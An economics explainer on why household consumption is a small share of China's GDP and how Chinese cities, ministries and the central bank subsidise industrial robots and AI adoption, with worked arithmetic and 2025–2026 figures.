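# China's Subsidies for Automation and AI and Its Low Household Consumption

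## Why households account for so little of China's spending

Household spending makes up an unusually small share of China's economy. In 2025 it was 40.0 percent of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year), according to *Raising the Household Consumption Rate by Smoothing Economic Circulation* (2026), an article in Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theory journal. The average across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was 59 percent in 2023, when China's share was 39 percent, according to the Washington think tank CSIS (2025).

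Chinese leaders have promised for nearly two decades to raise households' share of the country's spending, which economists call rebalancing. Meanwhile, the state has continued to support producers with grants, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land, and this support now reaches firms that install industrial robots or adopt artificial intelligence. Critics argue that such subsidies take income from workers and add factories whose output Chinese households cannot absorb. Defenders reply that a country with a shrinking workforce needs the machines, and that households gain from the extra output. Judging between these arguments first requires distinguishing several ratios that sound alike but matter to the debate in different ways.

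### The arithmetic of a low share

GDP is the sum of household consumption, government consumption, investment, and exports minus imports. Government consumption includes spending on things like teachers' pay and public hospitals, and investment covers machines, buildings and roads. The household consumption share is household consumption, not including government consumption, divided by GDP.

Households' share of China's spending depends on how much of the country's output reaches them as income after taxes and transfers, and on how much of that income they spend.

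household consumption ÷ GDP = (household disposable income ÷ GDP) × (1 − household saving rate)

The official household survey, the National Bureau of Statistics' *Households' Income and Consumption Expenditure in 2025*, recorded income of 43,377 yuan per person and spending of 29,476 yuan, so households saved 32 percent of their income. The Economist's *How Economists Have Underestimated Chinese Consumption* (2023) put household disposable income at 62 percent of national income in 2020. National income is GDP plus net earnings from abroad, and in China it is close to GDP. If households receive roughly 60 percent of GDP and spend roughly two-thirds of that, their consumption is about 40 percent of GDP, which matches the official share.

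In the United States, by comparison, household consumption is about 68 percent of GDP. Michael Pettis, a finance professor at Peking University, puts household income in Western countries at 70 to 80 percent of GDP. If the American figure is 75 percent, households there spend about nine-tenths of their income, since 0.75 × 0.90 is 0.675.

If Chinese households kept their present share of GDP but saved only a tenth of their income, consumption would rise from 40 to 54 percent of GDP. If they received 75 percent of GDP and still saved a third, it would rise to 50 percent. Neither change alone closes the gap. Martin Wolf of the *Financial Times* told the American economist Stephen Roach that China can lower its saving rate or enlarge the household share of national income, as Roach recounts in *How Should Chinese Consumers Rebalance?*. Caixin Global's *What's Behind China's Urgent Consumption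 Problem* (2025) also attributes low consumption to both high saving and the low household share of income.

China's household survey understates households' share of GDP. Multiplying the survey's income per person by China's 1.4 billion people gives about 61 trillion yuan, only 43 percent of the 140.2 trillion yuan of GDP in the National Bureau of Statistics' *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* for 2025. The same method puts household spending at about 30 percent of GDP, compared with 40 percent in the national accounts. The accounts include income and spending that the survey misses, much of it belonging to the rich. The survey is therefore a poor guide to household income's share of GDP, though a decent one to how fast incomes grow. Its saving rate is probably also too low, since household spending of 40 percent of GDP and The Economist's figure of 62 percent for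 household income imply that households save 35 percent of their income.

### Where the unspent money goes

Whatever a country's households and government do not consume, the country saves. National saving therefore includes the profits that firms retain as well as the money families put in the bank. A country can invest its saving at home or lend it abroad, and lending abroad is the counterpart of selling foreigners more than one buys from them. This gives a second piece of accounting:

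national saving − investment = current account balance

A country's current account balance is its exports minus imports, plus net income and transfers from abroad. By definition, it also equals national saving minus investment. The International Monetary Fund's yearly review of China's economy, *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026), estimated national saving at 42.1 percent of GDP in 2025 and investment at 38.8 percent, which leaves a current account surplus of 3.3 percent.

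Using the round numbers above, household saving is about 20 percent of GDP (a third of 60), so firms and governments account for more than half of national saving. If automation leads a firm to keep more profit instead of paying higher wages, national saving rises even if households don't change their saving habits.

The identity also shows why weak consumption affects other countries. Between 2024 and 2025, on the IMF's estimates, investment fell from 40.6 to 38.8 percent of GDP, while saving fell only from 42.9 to 42.1 percent. Household and government consumption rose by less than investment fell, as shares of GDP, so the surplus grew by one percentage point of GDP. The identity cannot establish the cause. IMF staff stress weak demand at home and low inflation, which has made Chinese goods cheaper relative to those of trading partners. Chinese officials told them that the country's export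 strength comes from economies of scale, integrated supply chains and a large educated workforce, with industrial policy playing a secondary role.

### From the 1990s to 2025

Household consumption used to be a larger share of the economy. In the table below, the consumption figures for 1981, 2010 and 2025 come from Qiushi, those for 2022 and the income shares from The Economist, and the figure for 2005 from Roach's *China's Failed Rebalancing* (2026). The 1995 figure is back-calculated from the 6.2-point fall since that year reported in *Repairing Two Statements to Boost Consumption* (2026), a summary of a research note on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN.

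| Year | Household consumption, % of GDP | Household disposable income, % of national income |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 53.3 | – |
| 1995 | about 46 | – |
| 2005 | 39.8 | – |
| 2010 | 34.9 | 56 |
| 2020 | – | 62 |
| 2022 | 37 | – |
| 2025 | 40.0 | – |

Much of the decline in consumption's share came during years of very fast growth, when Chinese families were also getting richer. Household consumption in 2025 was more than 300 times its 1978 level before adjusting for inflation, but investment grew almost 400-fold, according to Qiushi. Pettis (2024), in *Why Is It So Hard for China to Boost Domestic Demand?*, says households hardly noticed that their incomes were growing more slowly than GDP, because incomes were still rising 7 or 8 percent a year while GDP grew 10 or 11 percent. In March 2007 the premier, Wen Jiabao, called the economy "unstable, unbalanced, uncoordinated, and unsustainable".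 Consumption's share reached its low in 2010.

Assessments of the record since then depend heavily on the starting year. Qiushi counts from 2010 and reports a gain of 5.1 points. Roach counts from 2005, the latest year for which Wen had a figure when he spoke, and calls rebalancing an "abject failure". Roach also expected the 2025 share to be below its 2005 level. It was 0.2 points higher, but so small a gain over twenty years does little to support the official account. Qiushi concedes that the low share, once an acceptable tradeoff for rapid industrialization, has become a sign that China's growth model no longer fits its stage of development.

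A broker's research note summarized by CFi.CN attributes 5.6 of the 6.2 points lost since 1995 to households spending less of their income. Changes on the income side nearly cancel out: a change in the structure of income took away 1.9 points, while a higher labour share (the part of national income that workers receive) gave back 0.8 and redistribution 0.4. These estimates deserve only light weight because CFi.CN does not name the broker or give its method. Comparing only the two endpoints also hides a good deal of movement, since according to the note both the income share and the willingness to spend weakened in the 2000s and recovered after 2010.

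The recovery since 2010 looks rather different from the long decline. In 2010 households spent about 62 percent of their income (34.9 divided by 56). If they had kept spending at that rate while their income share rose to 62 percent, consumption would have reached roughly 38.6 percent of GDP. That increase would be nearly three-quarters of the actual gain by 2025. This estimate assumes that the income share has not changed since 2020, and it could easily be off by a point or two. Still, it suggests that the rise in households' income share has contributed more to the recovery than any increase in the proportion of income they spend.

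### Transfers from households to producers

Pettis blames households' low share of income, which he attributes to policies that move money from households to the firms and governments that build things. Bank deposits are the clearest case. Until 2015 regulators capped the interest that banks could pay households, the economy's main savers, and banks lent the money cheaply to state-owned enterprises, local governments and large businesses. Household deposits were about 165 trillion yuan in September 2025, or 122 percent of GDP, according to the World Bank's *China Economic Update* (2025), so each percentage point of interest that savers forgo is worth about 1.2 percent of GDP a year to whoever gets the cheaper money. The caps are gone, but officials still steer deposit and lending rates, and the World Bank finds that real returns to savers remain low.

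Low wages are another channel for these transfers. China's household registration system, the *hukou*, ties access to public services to a person's registered home, often a village they left years ago. The IMF's figures imply that some 200 million migrants lack urban registration in the cities where they live. Pettis argues that the system limits their legal rights in disputes with employers, and that limits on workers' right to organize hold wages down more generally. He estimates that the transfers, including land that governments took from its occupants and pollution that residents had to live with, sometimes came to 4 or 5 percent of GDP a year in the 2000s.

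Two Chinese sources lend this some support. *An Estimate of the Size and Uses of China's Public-Sector Resources* (Lu 2026), a working paper by a Peking University economist, puts the resources used by the public sector in 2023 at 48 percent of GDP. About 25.5 points went into investment and productive capacity, and 22.5 into supporting household and government consumption. Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, writes that some firms compete by squeezing costs and prices, which limits wages and the earnings of the self-employed.

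If Pettis is right, a temporary consumer stimulus should raise consumption only temporarily. A lasting rise would require household income to grow faster than GDP for years, so the share going to business, local governments or Beijing would have to shrink. This shift would also hurt manufacturers, since on this view cheap credit and restrained wages are a large part of why they are so competitive. The theory seems to me weakest on this last point, because the household income share rose by 6 percentage points between 2010 and 2020 without making China's manufacturers less competitive. Pettis's partial answer is that from around 2010 more and more investment lost money, and local governments covered the losses by borrowing. Part of the cost therefore became public debt, which households have yet to pay.

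### Saving out of caution

IMF staff put more weight on the household saving rate. Chinese households save a much larger share of their income than households in comparable countries, which the IMF attributes to ageing, thin social spending and migrants' poor access to benefits. People save more when they expect to pay for hospital bills or a long retirement mostly on their own. Roach agrees and considers this the most important long-run obstacle to Chinese consumer demand.

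The best evidence that weak social insurance raises saving comes from comparing people with different coverage. Using a large Chinese panel survey, IMF staff found that urban households with rural registration save more than those with urban registration, after controlling for household characteristics, though they live in the same kinds of places. Household confidence has also changed. House prices have fallen since 2021, and housing made up 47 percent of household assets in 2022. In the central bank's surveys of urban depositors for the second and third quarters of 2025, more than 62 percent said they would rather save more than spend or invest.

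Low interest rates may lead Chinese households to save more, although textbook models predict that they would save less. Many households seem to be saving towards a fixed target, such as a sum for retirement, and a lower return means that they must put away more to reach it. The World Bank cites two studies of Chinese data that found saving rates rose as real interest rates fell. If households do respond this way, the low deposit rates that Pettis criticizes reduce consumption both by lowering household income and by raising the share of it that households save. The low-income and high-saving explanations would then overlap more than their supporters sometimes allow.

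If caution is the main reason Chinese households save so much, better pensions, health cover and access to urban services should reduce saving without any cut in support for industry. The IMF estimates that higher social spending and faster hukou reform could raise consumption by up to 3 percent of GDP in the medium term, a small part of the 19-point gap between China and the OECD average. Rhodium Group's *No Quick Fixes* (2024) points out that poorer Chinese households save very little, so a lower saving rate would not release much spending among them, and concludes that only government-led redistribution of income would raise consumption enough. Chinese officials told the IMF that culture, demography and the stage of development also drive saving, and that any change will be slow.

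### How much consumption the statistics miss

Other economists argue that much of the gap comes from undercounting. *Reestimating China's Underestimated Consumption*, a paper by the economist Zhang Jun and a co-author, identifies three problems. Companies pay for a lot of private consumption that official statistics do not record as such. Statisticians have valued owner-occupied housing at construction cost, which is well below what the owners would pay in rent. The surveys behind the consumption figures also underrepresent rich households. After correcting for housing and the missing rich households, the paper estimated total consumption, household and government together, at close to 60 percent of GDP, about 10 percentage points above the official figure at the time.

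Household consumption may also look low partly because of how China records benefits in kind. Households receive schooling, medical reimbursements and subsidized canteen meals, but China's accounts have usually recorded these as government consumption. They came to 6.8 trillion yuan in 2020, The Economist reported. Counting them raises households' share of national income that year from 62 to 69 percent. It also raises household consumption in 2019 to 45 percent of GDP, up from 39 percent in 2010 on the same basis, a stronger recovery than the usual figures show.

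These corrections are valid and matter when comparing the 40 percent figure with a Western one, but they do not eliminate the gap. Counting benefits in kind as household rather than government consumption does not change total consumption, which Li and He's *Consumption's Share of GDP Should Rise in the 15th Five-Year Plan Period* puts at 55.6 percent of Chinese GDP in 2023, against 81.3 percent in the United States, 75.4 in Japan and 67.8 in South Korea. The world average was 17.4 points higher than China's. Luo's *How to Raise the Household Consumption Rate Markedly* (2026) excludes both owners' notional rent and medical spending from the comparison, and China is still well below the United States.

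If statisticians had missed some household consumption altogether, adding it back would increase GDP too, so raising consumption's share from 40 to 59 percent would require finding missing spending worth 46 percent of today's GDP. If they had instead recorded it as investment, reclassifying 19 percent of GDP would be enough, but that is nearly half of all the investment China reports. Correcting the records would also leave the current account surplus unchanged, because the surplus shows up in trade with the rest of the world, and consumption recorded as investment overstates saving and investment by the same amount.

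Spending data may also understate how much Chinese households consume, because many services are cheap. By Qiushi's figures, education in China cost 54 percent of its American price in 2021, health care 31 percent and housing 32 percent. Yu Fei and Guo Kai, economists at the Chinese think tank CF40, conclude that consumption measured in physical volume may be nearly twice what spending data indicate. This seems right as a point about living standards, but it has little bearing on whether Chinese households spend enough to buy what Chinese factories make, because factories have to cover their costs at actual prices. Yu and Guo themselves want more consumption to help balance trade.

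### The 2026 figures

Consumption has been weak in 2026. Retail sales of consumer goods, which include restaurant meals, rose 1.0 percent in the first ten months from a year earlier, according to *China's retail sales of goods, services up 2.5 pct* (2026) by Xinhua, the state news agency. They grew 3.7 percent in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's retail sales up 3.7 pct in 2025* (2026). Consumer prices rose 0.9 percent over the same ten months of 2026, so the volume of goods sold hardly grew. Sales of services rose faster, by 4.9 percent. Retail sales are only a rough proxy for household consumption, though, and part of the weakness is probably due to households having bought goods early. In 2025 the government enlarged its subsidies for trading in old cars and appliances, and the IMF expected the scheme mainly to bring purchases forward.

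Producer prices had been falling for more than three years when the IMF wrote its review, but they rose 2.7 percent in January to October 2026 and 5.7 percent in October alone, according to official figures in *The National Economy Was Stable Overall in October* (Peng, 2026). These increases do not show a recovery in household spending. Firms' input prices rose faster than the prices they charged, and consumer prices excluding food and energy rose just 0.8 percent in October. Over the same ten months, fixed investment fell 8.1 percent and exports rose 17.6 percent, so the growth in demand for Chinese output came largely from abroad.

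Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026) reported that household income per person grew 5.3 percent in nominal terms in the first three quarters. GDP rose by 5.7 trillion yuan to 107.11 trillion, a slightly faster nominal growth rate of about 5.6 percent. At those rates, a household income share of 60 percent of GDP would fall to about 59.8 percent. China's population is also shrinking by about a quarter of a percent a year, so total household income grew slightly more slowly than income per person, and the share would fall to about 59.7 percent.

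Households' share of GDP has fallen in 2026, after rising the year before. In 2025 household income, as measured by surveys, rose about 5 percent while nominal GDP rose about 4 percent, because falling prices held down firms' revenues while wages and pensions kept rising. With producer prices rising again, industrial profits grew 15.5 percent in the first nine months of 2026, about three times as fast as household income. Some of that growth is a rebound from a weak period.

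This evidence is thin. Xinhua's real growth rates, 4.4 percent for income per head and 4.6 percent for GDP, can't show whether the household share of income changed, because statisticians adjust the two for inflation with different price indexes. The nominal comparison takes income from a household survey that misses many of the rich and GDP from national accounts that include them, so in a year when profits flowed to wealthy owners, the household share could appear to fall when it hadn't. The comparison also covers only income. Households could receive a smaller share and still spend more of it, though there is little sign of that in the retail figures. Nor can the comparison separate the effect of subsidized machines from that of more expensive inputs, a weak job market or the recovery in profits. If a gap of this size between income and GDP growth lasted ten years, it would lower the household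 income share from 60 percent to about 57 or 58 percent, but the next revision of GDP could remove three quarters of the gap.

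## How the state pays for robots and AI

China funds robots and AI through separate schemes rather than a single budget. National plans name the industries and technologies that officials should favour, and cities, provinces, the finance ministry and the central bank each pay in their own way. A factory can draw on several of these schemes, and what it gets depends a good deal on its city.

### From national plans to local money

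In 2015 the government issued Made in China 2025, an industrial strategy to upgrade ten industries, including robotics. *Unpacking China's industrial policy and its implications for Europe* (García-Herrero and Schindowski, 2024) describes how such a plan takes effect. Five-year plans set broad and often vague aims, sector plans add detail, and each province adapts the result to its own industries. A 2021 sector plan for robotics set a target of 500 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers by 2025.

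Under the Little Giants scheme for specialised smaller manufacturers, firms apply to their province, which recommends candidates to the industry ministry in Beijing for a final decision. The formal criteria don't seem to be strictly enforced. A Little Giant should earn 70 percent of its revenue from its main business, but García-Herrero and Schindowski report that almost all the listed firms in the scheme fall short.

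The State Council launched AI Plus in August 2025 with a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI applications by 2027. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, shifts the emphasis from conventional automation to robots that use AI. Thousands of sector and regional plans must now align with it, according to Takayuki Ito, president of the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, in the federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Both documents mainly set aims, and the money comes from the programmes that ministries and cities set up in response.

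### Grants for buying machines

Guangzhou began paying 20 percent of the price of robots from local makers as early as 2014, according to Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues (*Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*, 2026). Ma (*How Do Robot Subsidies Affect Aggregate Productivity and Firm Dispersion?*, 2024) searched a database of Chinese laws and regulations and found 244 city policies that subsidised the purchase or lease of robots between 2014 and 2023. By 2023, 93 cities, about a third of the total, had such a policy. Most paid 5 to 30 percent of the cost, and the average was 17.5 percent.

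About 85 percent of these policies set no conditions on a firm's size or qualifications. But about 43 percent paid only for locally made robots, and another 28 percent offered larger subsidies for them, so a city that subsidises its factories is usually also subsidising its robot makers.

Under current rules from Guangzhou's Bureau of Industry and Information Technology (2025), for example, an industrial firm can get a grant for up to 20 percent of the price of new production equipment, with a limit of 30 million yuan per project. The firm applies to its district, which checks the paperwork, and the city adds approved projects to a pool that it funds with the province. The final rate depends on that year's budget and the number of applicants. Guangdong's Department of Industry and Information Technology (2025), which runs the provincial side, accepts private, state-owned and foreign-owned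 firms.

Under these rules, a project needs at least 5 million yuan of new equipment to qualify. That is about 18 robots at the average price Ma gives, so a small workshop that wants one or two robots gets nothing. The city also pays only after a project is finished. Its 2026 funding round covers projects completed in 2024, so a firm must first cover the full cost itself.

Guangzhou's form for setting each project's performance targets covers the money invested, the number of new machines, whether production capacity has risen, tax paid, and energy use. Applicants report separately how many jobs the project adds, but the targets do not include jobs or wages. This gives officials a reason to favour investment and capacity, and little reason to consider who receives the income.

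Poorer cities offer similar terms. Huainan, a coal-mining city in Anhui province, aims its scheme mainly at robot makers. It pays them 20 percent of equipment investment on projects above 5 million yuan, and 30 percent on the part above 20 million (Huainan city government, 2025). It also gives robot buyers up to 1 million yuan on top of the provincial award. The city and its counties each pay half the cost.

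The central government also funds grants with long-dated treasury bonds. In its 2026 report to the legislature, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, said this fund totalled 200 billion yuan in 2025 and had led to more than 1 trillion yuan of investment. The government had allocated another 200 billion yuan for 2026 by early July, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China Disburses 200 Billion Yuan in Ultra-long Special Treasury Bonds* (2026). Firms apply through their city. The Shanghai Development and Reform Commission's *Notice on Implementing the 2026 Equipment Renewal and Trade-in Policies* (2026) includes electronics factories, hospitals, shopping centres and old residential lifts in its eligible list.

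The NDRC's figures imply that the state pays around 20 percent of the cost of these projects. Xinhua's *China allocates new batch of ultra-long special treasury bonds for equipment upgrades* (2026) reports that a January 2026 batch provided 93.6 billion yuan for about 4,500 projects worth more than 460 billion, which is about the same ratio. The project totals are the full cost of every project that received money, and they don't show how many of the projects firms would have carried out anyway.

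### Cheap loans

The central bank supports automation and AI mainly through relending, which means lending to commercial banks on condition that they lend to approved borrowers. According to a guide for firms in Chongqing (2026), after a bank lends to a firm whose project is on the approved list, the People's Bank of China lends the bank 60 percent of the amount at 1.25 percent for a year and can extend the loan twice. The project must cost more than 2 million yuan, include new equipment as well as buildings, and already be under construction.

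The People's Bank of China's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) records a 300-billion-yuan increase in this programme's quota for technology and equipment loans during 2025. Jiemian's *China expands tech upgrade relending program to 1.2 trillion yuan* reports that the quota reached 1.2 trillion yuan in 2026, up from an original 500 billion, and that AI is now an eligible sector.

The finance ministry also pays part of the interest on equipment loans, and in 2026 it raised this subsidy from 1 to 1.5 percentage points. Under a separate Finance Ministry notice (2026), smaller private firms get the same 1.5 points for up to two years on loans of up to 50 million yuan, which saves them at most 750,000 yuan a year. Industrial robots and AI are among the eligible fields. The subsidy halves the interest bill for a firm that borrows at 3 percent, but it saves little on the purchase of a single robot.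 On a loan of 280,000 yuan, it saves 4,200 yuan a year, while a 20 percent grant is worth 56,000 yuan.

### Tax and land

Any profitable firm can use the tax rules without being selected by an official. A finance ministry rule that runs to the end of 2027 lets a firm deduct the full price of a machine costing up to 5 million yuan from its taxable profit in the year of purchase. Without the rule, the firm would spread the deduction over ten years. At a 25 percent tax rate and a 5 percent discount rate, the earlier deduction is worth about 4.5 percent of the machine's price. Firms can also deduct twice what they spend on research and development, which at the same tax rate saves them 25 yuan more per 100 yuan spent than an ordinary deduction would. A manufacturer that develops its own AI software can benefit, but a loss-making start-up gains little until it earns a profit.

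Tax relief has become a larger share of state support. Rhodium Group's *Far From Normal* finds that over the past decade direct grants grew at about the same pace as GDP, while tax benefits grew faster.

Cheap land is a less visible subsidy. Local governments control the supply of urban land and lease it to factories, often for far less than housing developers pay. National rules set a minimum price for industrial land, but since 2009 provinces have been able to let priority industries with compact sites pay as little as 70 percent of that minimum. The discount helps any favoured factory, automated or not, but it lowers the cost of building a new, highly automated plant relative to hiring more people in an old one.

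### Investment funds and computing vouchers

Some of the money buys shares in companies. Grant-Chapman and colleagues report that in March 2025 the NDRC announced a fund that aims to direct 137 billion dollars into AI and robotics start-ups over 20 years, and that Beijing and Guangzhou each have funds of 10 billion yuan for robotics. They also cite a Reuters count of more than 20 billion dollars in support for the robot industry in late 2024 and early 2025, including grants, loans, tax credits and state venture capital. The state may get its money back from an equity stake, unlike a grant. Cities also draw in private money. Huainan, for example, pays fund managers 1 percent of what they invest in unlisted companies, up to 2 million yuan.

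The AI equivalent of a robot subsidy is a voucher that covers part of a firm's bill for renting computing power. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of these vouchers in July 2025, along with 300 million for the use of AI models and 100 million for training data. Other AI money goes to particular projects. In January 2026, Shanghai's economy and information technology commission (2026) called for model factories under AI Plus. An applicant must build at least five datasets, five AI models or agents, and five uses that clearly cut costs or raise efficiency.

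Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, subsidizes both the firm that hosts a robot trial and the firm that supplies the technology. Under the district government's *2026 Guide to Support for Application Projects*, the host receives up to 2 million yuan once the project passes inspection, and the supplier receives up to 3 million, with 40 percent of that in advance. Shanghai's measures of July 2026 offer up to 10 million yuan for AI-driven robots working in real factories, according to China Electronics News (2026). Although these sums are large for the firms concerned, they are tiny relative to the economy.

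### The IMF's estimate of 4 percent of GDP

The most widely quoted total for all Chinese industrial policy comes from *Industrial Policy in China*, an IMF working paper (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025). It covers cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land given to private and state-owned firms in favoured sectors. The data come from listed companies' financial reports and the land registry. To add the different forms of support together, the paper converts each into a cash grant of equal value. A cheap loan, for example, counts only for the interest that the borrower saves.

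The total is about 4 percent of GDP a year. Cash subsidies make up roughly 2 percentage points, tax benefits roughly 1.5, and land and credit around half a point each. In 2025, 4 percent of GDP was about 5.6 trillion yuan, or a tenth of what households spent.

The paper also uses a model to estimate how this support affects productivity. Subsidies lead favoured firms to produce too much, while trade barriers and regulation hold production down elsewhere, so labour and capital end up where they add less. Garcia-Macia and colleagues estimate that this lowers total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by 1.2 percent. This lowers the level of output by about 1.7 trillion yuan at 2025 prices, but does not take 1.2 points off growth every year. Unlike the 4 percent, which is mostly a transfer from the state to firms, this is a real loss to the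 economy. Any gains from learning or from technology that spreads between firms would reduce it.

The 4 percent estimate is uncertain mainly because it extends data on listed companies to the whole economy. Listed firms received 249.7 billion yuan in cash subsidies in 2022, according to García-Herrero and Schindowski, which was about 0.2 percent of GDP and less than 2 percent of the firms' revenue. The IMF figure for cash subsidies is around ten times larger, so it depends heavily on assumptions about unlisted firms.

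Narrower methods give smaller totals. CSIS's *Red Ink* found support of at least 1.73 percent of GDP in 2019, an estimate the think tank describes as conservative. *Two Decades of Chinese Industry Subsidies* (Xiang, Yin and Zi, 2026) used the subsidies China reports to the World Trade Organization and found direct fiscal support of about 0.8 percent of GDP since 2008. Much of the difference comes from what each study counts, and governments have little reason to report every subsidy to their trading partners. The true figure is probably well above 0.8 percent, but the 4 percent estimate has a wide margin of error.

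IMF staff repeated the figure in their 2026 review and compared it with state aid in the European Union, which was about 1.5 percent of GDP in 2022, though they acknowledged that international comparison is difficult. They advised China to cut unwarranted support by about 2 percent of GDP over the medium term. Some economists would rather give that money to households. The Edge Singapore reported that China disputed both the scale of its policies and the claim that they are wasteful.

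### How much of it pays for automation and AI

Nobody has published a figure for this. The IMF paper breaks down its total by instrument, not by how firms used the money, and Chinese budgets don't separate robots from other equipment. The table gives a rough estimate based on the programmes above.

| Programme | Yearly size, billion yuan | % of 2025 GDP | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| City robot subsidies, if every robot installed in 2024 had drawn the average rate | about 15 | 0.01 | Many cities pay nothing |
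| Treasury-bond grants for equipment | 200 | 0.14 | Includes hospitals, lifts and buses |
| Support for the robot industry, Reuters count | about 140 | 0.10 | Includes loans and equity |
| National AI and robotics fund, spread over 20 years | about 50 | 0.04 | Equity, and partly private money |
| Interest subsidy, if banks use the whole relending quota | about 30 | 0.02 | Covers many sectors |

The first row multiplies 295,000 robots by Ma's average price of 40,000 dollars and average subsidy of 17.5 percent. The last row is 1.5 percent of 2 trillion yuan, the amount of loans that a 1.2-trillion-yuan quota would support if it covered 60 percent of them.

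The rows sum to about 0.3 percent of GDP, less than a tenth of the IMF's total, even though they count some money twice and include a lot of spending unrelated to automation. They leave out the tax deductions, for which no breakdown exists, and general support to industries that happen to automate heavily. A car maker that gets cheap land and a tax holiday can spend the savings on robots without applying for a robot subsidy. This general support may well matter more than the robot subsidies. Because robot subsidies are a very small part of industrial policy, the critics' case against the policy as a whole does not automatically apply to them.

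### Which purchases a subsidy changes

An invented example shows what a grant does to a firm's decision. Suppose a robot costs 280,000 yuan, which is Ma's average price at 7 yuan to the dollar. It lasts eight years, the firm's money costs 5 percent a year, and upkeep and power cost 28,000 yuan a year. The yearly cost of the robot is then:

yearly cost = price × (1 − subsidy rate) × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) + upkeep

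Here r is the cost of capital and n is the asset's life in years. The fraction converts a single payment into equal yearly payments, and it is 0.155 for these numbers.

| Yuan | No subsidy | 20 percent subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Price to the firm | 280,000 | 224,000 |
| Yearly cost of the price | 43,300 | 34,700 |
| Upkeep and power | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| Total yearly cost | 71,300 | 62,700 |

The subsidy changes a firm's decision only if the robot would save it between 62,700 and 71,300 yuan a year in wages. If a worker costs 100,000 yuan a year, that means a robot that does between 63 and 71 percent of one person's work. A firm that would save 100,000 yuan a year buys the robot with or without the subsidy, so the 56,000 yuan simply goes to its owners. A firm that would save 50,000 yuan does not buy the robot even with the subsidy.

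Installation and programming often add a lot to the cost of a robot. They would raise both break-even points but not the gap between them, because a grant on the robot alone is still worth about 8,700 yuan a year. The gap narrows if the grant arrives late. A grant of 56,000 yuan that arrives two years after the purchase is worth about 51,000 yuan at the time of purchase to a firm that borrows at 5 percent, and only 39,000 to one that borrows from an informal lender at 20 percent. The second firm may not be able to raise enough money to buy the robot.

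### What happened in cities that subsidised robots

Cities introduced the subsidies at different dates, so Ma could estimate their effects by comparing 63 cities that had a subsidy by 2020 with 219 that did not. For each group of adopters, Ma builds a comparison group from the other cities, weighted so that its trend before the subsidy matches the adopters' trend. The estimated effect is any gap that opens between the two groups after the subsidy starts.

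Applications for robotics patents rose by about 13 percent, and the number of new robot-making firms by about 30 percent. The total number of new manufacturing firms fell by 14 percent, with larger falls in cars, electronics and electrical equipment. At industrial firms with more than 20 million yuan in annual sales, turnover rose by 7.8 percent, assets by 6.4 percent and employment by 5.8 percent. The subsidy had no clear effect on patents in general or on new service firms, which suggests that Ma's results do not merely reflect the general boom in these cities.

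Ma explains the pattern by access to finance. A uniform subsidy lowers the price of robots for every firm but does not help firms that cannot borrow. Large firms automate, cut their costs and take customers from small firms, and fewer new firms enter the market. Guangzhou's minimum project size and late payment of subsidies would also favor large firms.

No city-level count of robots in use exists, so the study cannot show directly that subsidised firms bought more robots. Ma argues that extra demand will show up among local robot makers because of local preference. Patents are a weak proxy, though, since firms in China also file them to qualify for other support.

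Richer cities with more large factories were also more likely to introduce subsidies, and the weighting can correct for this only as far as it shows up in past trends. Ma estimates that the entry of new manufacturers was down by some 70 percent five years after a subsidy began, which looks too large for a 17.5 percent grant on one type of machine to have caused alone. Rising land prices, higher wages or other industrial policies in the same cities probably account for part of the drop.

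Ma then builds a model of Chinese industry to estimate the overall effect of a 20 percent subsidy. Output rises by 1.2 percent, but total factor productivity falls by 2.4 percent, because firms use much more capital and it is spread more unevenly among them. In the model, a subsidy of up to 10 percent slightly improves welfare, and one above 20 percent reduces it. The average Chinese rate, 17.5 percent, lies between these thresholds. Ma's estimate of the productivity loss is probably too high, although the direction is plausible, because the IMF paper finds a loss half as large from all industrial policy together.

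### How much automation would have happened anyway

Chinese factories were buying robots in large numbers before most cities paid them to. Annual installations rose from about 15,000 in 2010 to 69,000 in 2015, when China was already the world's largest buyer, according to the IFR data in Ma's study. In 2014 only two cities had a purchase subsidy. Grant-Chapman and colleagues consider commercial causes arguably more important than policy, and point to rising wages, very large production runs and cheap local motors, sensors and batteries. They add that firms have an incentive to exaggerate their robot purchases to claim subsidies, so some of the adoption reported later may not have happened.

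The rules raise doubts about how much extra investment the money produces. Guangzhou pays for finished projects, and the relending programme requires that construction has begun. Firms may start building because they expect the money, but under these rules officials cannot easily distinguish them from firms that would have built anyway.

The only estimate at hand comes from Ma's model, in which a 20 percent subsidy raises demand for robots by 65 percent. In the model, about two-fifths of the robots bought under the subsidy are therefore additional, and firms would have bought the rest anyway. At a subsidy of 56,000 yuan per robot, the state pays about 142,000 yuan for each additional robot, or half its price.

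The 63 subsidising cities accounted for about half the turnover of China's larger industrial firms. If firms in these cities also bought half the robots, the subsidies explain about a fifth of national purchases, and if they bought nearly all of them, close to two-fifths. Both estimates rest on the model's assumption that firms respond strongly to price. A weaker response, such as the narrow band in the worked example suggests, would lower them. The effect could also be larger, because subsidies that helped Chinese robot makers grow may have made robots cheaper for every buyer, including firms in cities that paid no subsidies. Chinese makers supplied 57 percent of the robots installed in China in 2024, up from 30 percent in 2020.

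The effect of a robot subsidy on households depends on whether the firm would have bought the robot without it. If so, the subsidy moves public money to the firm's owners and leaves the number of jobs unchanged. If the firm buys the robot because of the subsidy, the subsidy also changes how much work the factory needs from people.

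## How automated Chinese industry is

Chinese factories had 2,027,000 industrial robots in use in 2024, twice as many as three years earlier, according to the IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). An industrial robot in these counts is a programmable machine with several joints, such as a welding arm on a car line. The counts exclude other automated equipment, such as conveyor belts and computer-controlled lathes.

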